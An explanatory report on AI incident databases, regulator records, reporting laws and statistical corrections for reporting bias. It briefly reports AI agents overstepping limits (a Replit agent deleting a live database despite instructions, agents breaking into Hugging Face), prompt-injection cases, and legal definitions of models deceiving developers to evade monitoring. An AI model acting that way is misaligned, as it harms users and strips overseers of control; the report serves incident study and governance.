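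Analysts should also note which version of the labels they used. In June 2025, the tracker's developers changed the severity scale from 0–10 to 1–5 and reclassified every incident (*Incident Tracker*, 2025).

### The Agent Incident Registry

Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, built their collection around mechanisms. They gathered 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates, which left 487 records of events disclosed from 2022 to early September 2026. Each record has a source and a supporting quotation. The fields cover what triggered the event, how independently the system was acting, and whether the AI acted by itself or a person acted on its output.

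Public AI incident databases separate actual harm from demonstrations. In July 2025, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database after being told repeatedly not to make changes, which counts as actual harm. A flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a malicious email extract private data counts as a demonstration because nobody documented harm to a customer.

Only 184 of the 487 records involve actual harm. More than half (285) come from researchers' demonstrations or responsibly disclosed vulnerabilities, and only five of those involve actual harm. The AIID would file many such cases as issues rather than incidents. An analyst who pooled the registry with the AIID's incidents without filtering it could easily mistake a popular research topic for a common failure.

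The registry's biggest limitation for comparing sectors is that it excludes audits of bias in model outputs and non-generative classifiers that decide eligibility or rank people. That rules out the hospital algorithm, Earnest's scorecard and COMPAS, along with much of the AI used in hiring, credit and public benefits. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the registry cannot support general claims about automated discrimination. The fields they describe also do not include the sector, so an analyst would have to add it.

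Even a registry designed to record mechanisms has large gaps. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources contain no information on how any safeguards performed. The researchers could not establish the system's level of tool access for any record. They also disclose a conflict of interest, since their employer sells security products for AI agents.

### What the AIID's editors find difficult

Some problems would remain however carefully someone designed the database. Paeth and colleagues describe four that the AIID's editors meet repeatedly.

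It can be unclear where an incident begins and ends. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false accusations of tax fraud against families. Nobody knows exactly when the faulty component entered the process. The harm continued long after the accusations, as families fell into severe financial difficulty and many children went into foster care. The AIID records the whole scandal as one incident, but an editor could justify recording one for each family. A search for failures in government would return very different results depending on that choice.

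News coverage can blur these boundaries further. Paeth and colleagues note that journalists sometimes merge separate disinformation episodes into one story and leave out the details that database editors need to tell them apart.

Other harms are spread so widely that no individual victim can be identified. One AIID incident concerns YouTube's recommendation system, which reportedly showed more election-fraud content to people who already doubted the result. Even if the overall effect damaged public debate, it is hard to say whether any particular viewer was harmed. The AIID's policy in 2024 was to include such cases. The October 2026 guide seems stricter, since it classifies aggregate patterns as issues rather than incidents unless editors can identify specific events, so older and newer entries may not be comparable.

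A single system can fail too many times for editors to record every case. A chatbot with millions of users, for example, can mislead thousands of them even if it rarely makes mistakes. The AIID's "variant" label was meant for such repeats, but editors can use it only if they know which system was involved. Sometimes the sources have already combined the events, as in an entry on a US investigation of Tesla's Autopilot that followed more than a dozen fatal accidents.

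Technical detail is often missing too. Compulsory reporting would only partly help, because some facts cannot be recovered. For example, it is often impossible to establish whether the harm would have happened without the AI system, because that depends on events that never took place.

Companies could supply some of the missing detail, but a company that writes an honest account of how its product hurt someone may have to hand it over in a lawsuit. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) says he had hoped that companies and governments would share incident data with the AIID, but that this has not happened in the way he expected. He advises governments to begin with security incidents, where sharing is politically easier. If they do, official data may cover attacks on AI systems well before it covers unfair decisions by those systems.

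### Combining the databases

The AIID is the most practical base for a combined dataset because it is downloadable and human editors have already linked reports to incidents. MIT's labels should be added as extra columns, matched by incident number. Adding them as extra rows would duplicate every incident, and a clustering program would group each incident with its own copy.

Kumar and colleagues' procedure is a good model for adding the other sources. They looked for candidates that shared an identifier, a source or a quotation, had the same vendor and date, or had similar titles. A person then reviewed every proposed match. The team also recorded each merger so others can check their decisions. About 19% of their candidates were duplicates. The share could be much higher for AIM and the AIID, which rely heavily on news.

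For AIM, names, places and dates are safer evidence than wording that two entries describe the same incident, as the two Turkish cases show. When an AIAAIC entry gives only a year, a shared source article may be the best evidence. Doubtful pairs should stay separate but flagged, so that the analyst can test whether merging them changes the result.

After removing duplicates, analysts still have to decide what to count. Suppose a search for one mechanism returns 40 articles about 12 crashes of the same car model, plus one article about a hospital's system and one about a lender's. That is 42 reports and 14 events, but only three systems. The 12 crashes provide a lot of evidence about the car but very little about whether the mechanism occurs across sectors. But if the hospital and the lender had bought the same product, counting systems would count them as one and hide the fact that they shared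 a component, so organisations are worth counting as well.

Popchanovska and colleagues treated AIM, AIAAIC and MIT's data as a single collection of 9,705 articles to catalogue how people respond to AI failures. They found explicit responses in 6,893 of the articles. Articles are a reasonable unit for this purpose because a second article about an event may describe a response that the first one missed, but they would be a poor unit for estimating how many organisations share a failure.

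The best starting point depends on the suspected mechanism. For misleading proxies in healthcare, lending and hiring, it is the AIID and AIAAIC, and the Agent Incident Registry can be ignored. The registry has much better information on agents that delete data or follow instructions in malicious emails. AIM is useful for spotting new stories quickly and finding cases that the AIID's editors have missed, provided someone reads the articles before treating an entry as an incident. None of the five databases can show which sector's AI fails most often, because none records how much each sector uses AI.

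## Records held by regulators in healthcare, finance, hiring and government

Regulators hold records of failures that never reach the press, sometimes with technical details that journalists could not obtain. They set up most of these records to track faulty devices, unfair loans or discriminatory employers, so an analyst usually has to work out which entries involve AI before comparing them. The table covers the main American records and some types of government record found in several countries.

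| Record | Main contents | Who can read it | Typical delay | Is AI marked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare: FDA device reports (MAUDE) | Product, maker, type of event, problem codes, narrative | Anyone | A month or more | No |
| Finance: consumer complaints (CFPB) | Product, issue, company, response, optional narrative | Anyone | About two weeks | No |
| Finance: bank examinations and model reviews | A model's purpose, data, tests and weaknesses | The regulator and the bank | Months, if a summary appears at all | Models are listed, whether or not they use AI |
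| Hiring: discrimination charges (EEOC) | Employer, alleged grounds, disputed practice | The parties; the public sees only totals | Many months | No |
| Hiring: New York City bias audits | Selection or scoring rates by sex and race | Anyone, if the employer posts them | Up to a year | Yes, but they do not record incidents |
| Government: audits, ombudsman reports, court rulings | Long narratives | Mostly public | Often years | Only in the text |
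| Government: algorithm registers | A system's purpose, owner and data | Anyone | Varies by agency | Usually, but they do not record failures |

### Healthcare

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes reports of medical device harms and malfunctions in a database called MAUDE. Manufacturers generally have 30 days to report a death, a serious injury or a malfunction that could cause either if it happened again. Hospitals have 10 working days to report deaths and serious injuries, and doctors and patients can report voluntarily. Because manufacturers must report some malfunctions even when nobody is hurt, MAUDE includes near misses that the EU's definition of a serious incident leaves out.

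MAUDE has no field for AI, so researchers search it for products on the FDA's separate list of AI-enabled devices. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, found 943 reports about devices cleared between 2010 and 2023. A handful of products accounted for nearly all the reports, so clustering them would mostly show patterns in those few products.

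A report about an AI medical device may have nothing to do with its AI. Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024) read 429 such reports for *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*. They judged that AI might have contributed to the event in 108 of them (25%). Another 148 contained too little information to tell.

Readers can still learn something about causes from MAUDE's narratives. *More than algorithms* (Lyell, Wang and colleagues, 2023) classified 266 events involving machine-learning devices. In 82% of them, the main contributor was a problem with the data going into the device. Only 7% of the events came from how people used the device, but these were about four times as likely to harm someone. Poor input data and misuse could occur in any sector, so these categories are more useful for comparing sectors than the FDA's product codes.

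However, MAUDE covers only medical devices. The FDA had cleared neither the ImpactPro algorithm nor Epic's sepsis tool when researchers exposed their failures, so someone who relied on MAUDE would probably have missed both. ImpactPro also did not malfunction in a way hospital staff would have noticed, and a patient who is never offered extra care has no obvious reason to report anything.

### Finance

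The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes complaints about banks, lenders and credit bureaus. It normally posts a complaint once the company has responded, or after 15 days, so its records appear sooner than those from the other sectors. Consumers can choose to publish their own account of what happened.

Those complaints seldom reveal how the system produced the outcome. Someone who applied to Earnest could see the interest rate on offer but probably not the college default rate in the scorecard. Searching the complaints for "algorithm" would mainly find those from people who had guessed that one was involved.

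American lenders must also give rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision, usually within 30 days. In 2022 the CFPB said this requirement applies even when a complex algorithm made the decision. These notices could help analysts group failures by cause, but lenders send them to individual applicants and no public body collects them all.

Bank supervisors have much better evidence. In 2011 guidance, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency told banks to keep an inventory of their models, test them independently and record their limitations. An examiner with these files could often establish why a model failed. But examination findings are confidential, and the public sees at most an anonymous summary. A January 2025 edition of the CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* described credit-scoring models with more than a thousand input variables but did not name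 the lenders, so an outsider could not tell whether two lenders had bought the same model. In April 2025 the CFPB planned to halve its examinations, which may make these summaries rarer.

### Hiring

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) receives tens of thousands of discrimination charges a year, and federal law forbids its staff to make them public. The agency publishes totals by the grounds for the charge, such as race or age, and by issue, such as hiring or pay. Workers usually have 180 or 300 days to file a charge, depending on the state, and investigations often take most of a year. A case becomes public if it reaches court.

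The EEOC's case against the tutoring company iTutorGroup shows how much detection can depend on luck. An applicant was rejected, applied again with a more recent date of birth and was offered an interview. The EEOC sued in 2022, alleging that the company had programmed its software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. The company settled for $365,000 in 2023. The EEOC's totals would count both a fixed age limit and the age bias that Bone and colleagues found in language models as age discrimination in hiring, although the mechanisms are different.

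New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent audit each year and publish a summary. The audits compare the tool's selection rates or scores across sexes and races. They can reveal a disparity but not its cause, and they would not have detected iTutorGroup's age limit because the law does not cover age.

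*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) found only 18 audit reports among 391 employers. It is unclear how many of the others broke the law, because employers decide for themselves whether it covers their tools.

### Government

Audits, ombudsman reports and court rulings are usually the most detailed public records of how an automated system failed. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, for example, the welfare agency averaged people's annual income across the year, compared the result with what they had reported each fortnight, and demanded repayment if the figures differed. It therefore told people with irregular earnings that they owed money when they did not. The Commonwealth Ombudsman described the averaging in April 2017. In November 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt based on the averaging was unlawful, and a royal commission reported in July 2023.

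The ombudsman's report described Robodebt's mistake six years before the royal commission finished. The system treated an annual average as a record of what someone earned in a given fortnight. A search limited to AI would miss Robodebt because it used simple arithmetic, but a machine-learning system could make the same mistake.

Several governments also publish registers of their algorithms, including the Netherlands, the UK and the US federal government. A register entry typically gives a system's purpose and owner, and sometimes its supplier. Entries do not record failures, but after one agency discovers a fault, an analyst can use the register to look for other agencies that use the same product.

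### Reporting duties in the European Union

Newer laws specifically require companies to report AI failures. Article 73 of the EU AI Act is the broadest as written, covering providers of high-risk systems, which include many tools for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. A provider must report a serious incident to the authority in the country where it happened within 15 days of learning about it. The limit is 10 days if someone died and two days if the incident seriously disrupted critical infrastructure.

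Article 73 of the EU AI Act should produce better evidence about causes than most sector records. The provider can send an incomplete report first but must then investigate. It must also tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

Article 73's exemptions could split evidence about one product. For medical devices, the article covers only breaches of fundamental rights obligations. If an AI scanner missed tumours, the provider would report that under the EU's device rules, but if the scanner discriminated against some patients, the provider would report that under Article 73. The same limit applies to other high-risk systems whose providers already have an equivalent reporting duty under EU law.

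Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but it is doubtful whether anyone has to comply yet. In July 2026 the European Union adopted the Digital Omnibus, which postponed the Act's main rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Omnibus did not postpone Article 73, but the article applies only to high-risk systems, and the Omnibus postponed the section that defines which systems those are.

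Article 111, also amended, exempts systems that reached the market before the postponed date unless their design later changes significantly. Every system on sale in December 2026 reached the market before that date. Public authorities' systems have a final deadline of August 2030. The amended provisions seem to favour the view that few providers, if any, have to report yet, although Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, treats the reporting duty as having applied since August 2026 to AI in some regulated products. Either way, few Article 73 reports are likely before 2028, and a low number would be a poor measure of how often systems fail.

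The Omnibus also divides the reports between authorities. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the European Commission's AI Office will supervise systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company makes both, along with AI in very large online platforms and search engines. Providers of those systems will send their serious incident reports to the AI Office. A hospital supplier and a recruitment company that both build on another company's model will report to national authorities, so the AI Office might not be the first to see that a flaw in the model affected both.

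Article 55 requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which the Act describes as posing systemic risk, to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". Under the Commission's reporting template, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. After its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI notified the AI Office. But Bastians and Herbosch (2026) warn in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that similar incidents may not be reportable in future.

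### Reporting duties in the United States

The main American duties cover only frontier developers, which train the most powerful general-purpose models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to report a "critical safety incident". As Sidhu and colleagues set out, this means one of four things:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and this leads to death or injury
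- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- developers lose control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk

Only the last can be reportable before anyone is harmed.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition and takes effect on 1 January 2027, under a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). It exempts universities and applies only to models developed or operated at least partly in New York, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). Members of the public will also be able to report incidents. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* lists the required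 contents of a report: the date, why the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. Reports do not have to include the cause, sector or affected product.

In October 2026, the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The task force put a defence official in charge of designing the disclosure process. Hoefer mentions no statute that would enforce the demand.

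The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) then published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of advanced AI agents. They define a "control incident" as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's safeguards. An event does not count if its primary cause was an outsider's malicious instructions. This distinction sorts events by mechanism, which few legal definitions do. The practices also cover near misses, and the agencies ask developers to keep tamper-resistant logs and analyse root causes.

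| Duty | Who reports | What triggers a report | Recipient and deadline | What is published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incident | National authority or AI Office; 2, 10 or 15 days | No requirement to publish reports |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incident | AI Office; without undue delay | No requirement to publish reports |
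| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services, 15 days; an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Anonymised annual summary from 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | New state office; 72 hours | Annual reports planned |
| US federal practices | Developers of advanced agents, voluntarily | Control incidents and near misses | NIST, NSA and CISA | No publication described |

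Reporting may be slower than these deadlines suggest. New York's 72 hours start when the developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, according to the governor's memo quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Detection can take much longer than that. Hoefer describes a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to police in July 2026, which the company noticed only in late September.

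The American reporting duties would not have covered the failures that motivated this subject, because the companies behind the hospital algorithm, Earnest's scorecard and iTutorGroup's age limit were not frontier developers, and no model had escaped control. In Europe, Article 73 could cover comparable hiring and lending systems once the postponement ends.

### What prevents pooling

Suppose several organisations buy the same identity-checking software, which often fails to recognise people with darker skin. A bank customer complains about being unable to open an account, a job applicant files a race discrimination charge, and an ombudsman investigates late benefit payments. Each regulator has recorded part of the same failure, but a computer comparing the records would find few similarities between them. The easiest way to link them would be by the software's name and version, which the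 people complaining probably do not know.

Newer reporting forms do cover the system itself, but Sidhu and colleagues found that they collect different information about it. The Commission's draft form for high-risk systems includes identifiers such as serial numbers and software versions, which would help analysts spot a shared product. Its questions about causes are open-ended, including "What went wrong with the system?" The OECD's reporting framework offers categories such as overreliance, human error and intentional misuse, which would help more with spotting shared working practices. Even dates may not match, because the Commission does not define an incident's "end date", which could be the day someone fixed the system or the day the harm stopped.

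Confidentiality is harder to overcome because a candid report can become evidence against the company. Hoefer notes that regulators, prosecutors and plaintiffs could use it to establish what the company knew and when. But companies that fail to meet the EU's reporting duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Latham & Watkins. Companies can also exploit unclear definitions, and DLA Piper (2025) reports broad industry criticism that several terms in the definition of a serious incident are vague.

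Even if regulators could share all their records, none of the American bodies described here has the task of comparing AI failures across healthcare, finance, hiring and government. The European Commission comes closest, because Article 73 requires national authorities to notify it immediately of every serious incident. The article does not require the Commission to look for common causes, but the Commission could choose to. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the AI Office presented a review of technological developments that included incidents in November 2026.

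The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement among frontier developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The agreement focuses on national security and public safety, and it is unclear how the companies use it. Hospitals and lenders would be unlikely to benefit unless a developer warned its customers.

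### Proposals for pooling

Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, set out the OECD's framework of 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory, to make reports comparable. They collected 88 possible criteria from four existing resources, including the AI Incident Database and a portal for product recalls. A criterion qualified if it appeared in at least three of the four or added essential detail.

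This method makes adoption easier, since many organisations already collect the information. But it favours questions found in existing records, which rarely show why a system failed. Perset and colleagues accept that governments may need additional guidelines to obtain information about causes from people with privileged access. The framework is also optional. In its draft guidance, the Commission aims to align with it "wherever possible", so the differences that Sidhu and colleagues describe are still possible.

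Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Georgetown University), recommend combining mandatory reports from organisations, voluntary reports from professionals and others, and reports from the public. A central authority would set minimum requirements, which each sector's agencies could adapt, and an independent agency would investigate significant incidents. Dixon and Frase draw partly on American healthcare, where voluntary reporting missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare. In transport, by contrast, investigative boards identify root causes and recommend safety measures based on them.

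The hybrid scheme suits comparisons across sectors because it keeps specialist agencies but gives them a common minimum. Its main drawback is the workload. Sidhu and colleagues warn that broader mandatory reporting could burden both the organisations that report and the authorities that receive the reports, especially if staff have to review each one by hand. They also note that members of the public may lack the technical knowledge to report well. More reports would then add accounts of harm but little evidence about mechanisms. But a high reporting threshold would exclude some of the failures that pooling is supposed to find, because some harms look trivial individually and become serious only in aggregate.

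Shaffer Shane of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, proposed a pilot database within the UK government department responsible for technology. It would begin with the most urgent gap in reporting and could eventually collect all reports from UK regulators. Starting small would limit the cost, but the database could not compare sectors until several regulators had joined.

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), a policy brief from an AI governance think tank, recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, and rules on what data developers must preserve. It also recommends that reporting rules cover near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, because California officials said the Hugging Face break-in fell below the state's reporting threshold.

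To encourage early and candid reports, GovAI suggests piloting safe harbours, which give companies some legal protection when they report. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* made a similar proposal. It is difficult to decide how much to protect. If the safe harbour covers only the report itself, lawyers might still obtain the underlying logs, and companies would remain cautious. If it covers the incident too, people who were harmed could lose a way to seek compensation. Detailed reports can also expose weaknesses to attackers, which is a reason to share some findings only with the organisations that need to fix those weaknesses.

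An investigation could establish how a failure happened far more reliably than a large collection of short reports could. But investigators can handle only a few cases and will probably choose the most serious, so a scoring error that slightly disadvantages people in several sectors might never be investigated. GovAI's proposals also concern frontier developers, so hospitals and lenders would still need a way to report failures and receive any relevant lessons.

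In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) propose extending reporting to companies that build and deploy products with models anyone can download, because developers often cannot observe what happens to these models after release. They summarise a memo from the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, which criticises the RAISE Act for defining its scope by the resources used to train a model. They argue that how independently a system acts, where it is deployed and what tools it can use are better guides to risk.

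That would do more than the frontier laws to reveal a shared component, because a hospital and a bank could name the same underlying model in their reports. It would also bring in many small organisations with little expertise or spare staff. Matias and Zhang recommend infrastructure that reduces the burden of reporting, but warn that the data will be unreliable until standards exist for reporting and analysing incidents. If thousands of companies began reporting before then, regulators could end up with another large set of records that they cannot compare.

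A cheaper first step would be to add the name and version of any automated system to the forms that regulators already use. Companies could often supply these details, although consumers could not. The CFPB, for example, already sends complaints to the company for a response, and it could also ask whether software made or influenced the decision. Companies might object that the answer reveals a trade secret or invites a lawsuit. The bureau could publish a code instead of the product's name, so that analysts could still see when two complaints involved the same system. Other regulators would have to use the same codes for analysts to compare complaints with records from hospitals or employers.

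## Correcting for what gets reported

If a database holds a hundred incidents from one sector and two from another, AI may fail more often in the first sector, people there may use it more, or their failures may be more likely to make the news. An analyst has to separate these explanations before treating a large group of incidents as evidence of a common mechanism, or a growing group as a warning. Epidemiologists face the same problem with diseases, since many patients never see a doctor and nobody knows exactly how many people were exposed. Two research teams have recently tried epidemiological methods on AI incidents.

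### Six filters between an event and a database

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, describe six filters that an event must pass before it appears in a public database:

1. **Detection:** the harm is noticeable.
2. **Attribution:** someone recognises it as an AI failure.
3. **Recording:** someone makes a record of the harm, and the record survives.
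4. **Disclosure:** the record reaches someone who reports it.
5. **Capture:** the database picks up the report.
6. **Scope:** the event fits the database's definition of an incident.

An event has to pass all six filters to enter the database, so the chances multiply. An event with a 90% chance at each filter has a 0.9⁶, or about 53%, chance of entering. With a 50% chance at each, that falls to 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%. Two events that did the same harm can therefore differ 34-fold in their chance of being recorded.

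These percentages are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real ones. The filters are also correlated, since a wealthy English-speaking victim is more likely to work out what happened, hire a lawyer and interest a journalist. Multiplying the percentages is still correct if each one is the chance that an incident passes that filter after passing the earlier ones.

An event must pass all six filters to enter the database, which also limits what a single reform can achieve. If a new law raised the chance of disclosure from 50% to 90%, but the chance of passing each of the other five filters stayed at 50%, the share of events in the database would rise only from 1.6% to 2.8%.

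Mengesha and colleagues contrast an American chatbot whose shocking output goes viral with a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country. The table suggests how each might fare.

| Filter | Viral chatbot output | Quiet credit-scoring error |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The user sees it immediately | Each applicant sees only a refusal or a high rate |
| Attribution | It plainly came from a chatbot | Applicants may not know that a model scored them |
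| Recording | Screenshots spread online | The evidence may disappear when the lender replaces the model |
| Disclosure | The company issues a statement | The lender stays silent and nobody can afford to sue |
| Capture | Many English-language articles cover it | No journalist covers it |
| Scope | It is a specific event | It is a statistical pattern, which editors may not count as an incident |

As in the credit case, most rejected job applicants never learn why they were rejected, and few would think to reapply with a different date of birth, as the iTutorGroup applicant did.

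### How reporting can hide or invent a shared mechanism

Suppose the same mechanism causes 100 failures in customer-service chatbots, 100 in lending and 100 in hiring. If each chatbot failure has a 90% chance of passing each of six reporting filters and the others have a 50% chance, the database will contain about 53 chatbot incidents and one or two from each of the other sectors, so the mechanism will look like a chatbot problem. Pooling the sectors does little to correct this, because the pool will still lack nearly all the lending and hiring failures.

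An analyst could also easily mistake a change in reporting for a fault spreading through a shared component. After a widely publicised scandal, people in every sector may become quicker to blame AI when something goes wrong. If the chance that an AI failure is attributed to AI rises from 50% to 90%, recorded incidents will increase by 80% in every sector at about the same time, even if the systems fail no more often.

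The legal system can have a similar effect. Anti-discrimination law gives people a reason to sue over biased lending or hiring, and Mengesha and colleagues think bias cases pursued in court have a moderate chance of reaching a database. A model that rejects applicants more or less at random may harm just as many people without giving any of them an obvious claim. In a database, discrimination could therefore look like the main failure that lenders and employers share, simply because it is the easiest one to take to court.

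Incident databases can influence the news they collect. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a post on the AI Incident Database's blog that said "Deepfake-enabled fraud is now a default business model". Four days later, the Guardian ran a headline citing a "study" that found such fraud happening on an industrial scale. If editors or software then add articles like that one as new evidence, the database is partly counting coverage that it prompted.

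### Who finds failures and who discloses them

The companies that run AI systems discovered few of the failures in public records, although they are well placed to notice them. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) examined 480 AIID incidents from 2020 to 2026, after excluding scams, misinformation and other cases with little bearing on its question. Internal monitoring detected only 24 of the 480 (5%). Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and lawsuits revealed the rest.

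The 5% figure may understate the share of failures that companies detect. Mumtaz and colleagues point out that the AIID probably misses many incidents that companies find and fix before anyone else notices. They also coded the incidents automatically from keywords and the database's own fields, so a company's monitoring would not count if no report mentioned it.

They also report that 87.5% of the internally detected incidents showed at least partial compliance with the EU AI Act's monitoring rules, compared with 5.3% of the others. This gap is less meaningful than it looks, because the compliance rating depended partly on how the incident was detected.

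Companies seldom respond in public after an incident either. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, found that 48 of the AIID's 962 incidents had a report tagged as an official response. Editors began tagging responses only in 2023, but the share among incidents added since then was still 5.8%. Incidents in which a large technology company had both built and used the system often drew little or no formal response, even though it was clear who was responsible.

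Financial filings are another possible source of information about AI failures, because companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must tell investors about material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 9,001 incidents from the AIID, AIAAIC and AIM with 18,229 filings from 328 companies. For 1,901 of the incidents, the comparison included filings from both before and after the event.

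Researchers used language models to sort the incidents and the company filings into the same 24 types of risk. In half of the 1,901 cases, the company did not disclose the relevant type of risk either before the incident or in its next filing. Filings mentioned the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation.

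Even the covered cases usually involved only a general warning. Companies themselves reported 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7%. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a similar result from Chincholikar and Chawla, who found incident-specific disclosures for 1.3% of the incidents they traced into SEC filings.

Filings would be an especially poor guide to failures in hospitals, banks and recruitment. Companies had already disclosed the relevant risk in 58% of cases when they had supplied the AI system, but in 24% when they had only used it, and many hospitals and employers buy their systems. Of the 9,001 incidents, 6,771 did not involve an SEC-registered company.

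Filings also show how a change in reporting can look like a change in risk. The share of incidents whose risk type companies never disclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. After ChatGPT was released, companies began disclosing many risks more often at the same time, which Allmendinger and colleagues interpret as a response to a shared shock. Someone who clustered the filings without the incident data might conclude that many companies had developed the same AI problems at once, when the increase came at least partly from companies starting to write about them.

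### Correcting for late reports

Recent months nearly always look safer than they were, because some reports have yet to arrive. Abraham and colleagues found an average delay of 170 days between an autonomous-vehicle incident and its reports in the AIID. A minority of very late reports raise that average, and the curve they fitted to the delays implies a median of about 17 days. The average also seems to include follow-up articles about incidents already public, so the first report often comes much sooner.

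Analysts can correct for reporting delays by nowcasting. They measure how long past reports took to arrive and estimate from those delays how many are still missing. For example, if 40% of incidents usually become public within a month and the database has four from last month, the estimated total is ten. Abraham and colleagues applied this adjustment to the latest six months of vehicle data, after discarding records with impossible dates or delays of more than five years.

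Analysts have to adjust for reporting delay separately for each kind of incident. For deepfakes since 2021, the median delay was one day. If an analyst pooled deepfakes with vehicle accidents, the most recent months would seem to show a shift towards deepfakes because the accident reports were still coming in. Failures in lending or public benefits can take years to surface, so their recent counts may be too low to adjust at all, since multiplying a count of zero by a correction factor still gives zero.

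Nowcasting needs the date of each event, not the date of its entry, because editors also add older events, as Atherton notes. It also assumes that past delays predict future ones, which may fail if editors start searching a new region or a reporting law takes effect. It can only estimate reports that will eventually arrive, so it cannot recover a credit-scoring error that nobody ever reports.

### Testing news reports against compulsory ones

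Autonomous vehicles provide a rare chance to check a news-based database against better records. California requires every company that tests these vehicles on public roads to report collisions to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within ten days, and the miles driven each year. Abraham and colleagues compared these collision reports with the AIID's autonomous-vehicle data, which contained 75 incidents and 565 reports from July 2014 to February 2025. The two series overlap from January 2019.

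The AIID recorded no more than four incidents in any month, while the DMV recorded as many as 22 collisions. The AIID count also barely rose and fell with the DMV count, so it gives little indication of when collisions increased or decreased.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Correlation between monthly counts (0 means no linear relationship, 1 a perfect one) | 0.12 |
| Best correlation after shifting one series by up to six months | 0.20, not statistically significant |
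| Months in which both series implied the same stage of risk | 15.3%, against 9.7% expected by chance |
| Turning points in the DMV data that also appeared in the AIID data | 2 of 5 |

The low correlation after shifting the series suggests that slow reporting was not the main problem, and the news-based series seems to have measured something else.

The clearest example followed Cruise's suspension of its robotaxi operations in October 2023, after one of its cars reportedly struck a pedestrian and dragged them 20 feet. Cruise's collisions in the DMV data then fell almost to zero, but average incident levels in the AIID were higher in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before. Abraham and colleagues attribute this increase to a surge in media coverage. It was not statistically significant, but anyone relying on it would have thought the danger was growing after Cruise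 had stopped operating.

The comparison probably makes the AIID look worse than it is, because the two sources cover different things. The AIID set includes incidents outside California, Teslas that a human driver was supervising, and a case about directions from the navigation app Waze during a wildfire. The DMV data cover only test vehicles in California. Some of the mismatch therefore comes from scope rather than journalists' choices. The paper also describes the overlap as 85 months, but the dates it gives span only 74, so either the count or the dates must be wrong.

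Abraham and colleagues also used the mileage data to adjust for exposure, the amount of use in which harm could have occurred. From December 2020 to November 2024, the AIID recorded 39 incidents while autonomous vehicles drove 23.4 million miles in California, or about 1.7 incidents per million miles. The monthly count was roughly flat, while the rate per mile appeared to fall. The decline was too uncertain to distinguish from no change (p = 0.27), so it doesn't establish that the cars were becoming safer.

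### Why statistical models were not enough

Abraham and colleagues had hoped to place each type of AI incident in one of six phases, from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated". They combined corrections for delay, exposure and media attention with methods for detecting changes in underlying risk. They concluded that this pipeline, and others like it, could not determine risk without human judgement.

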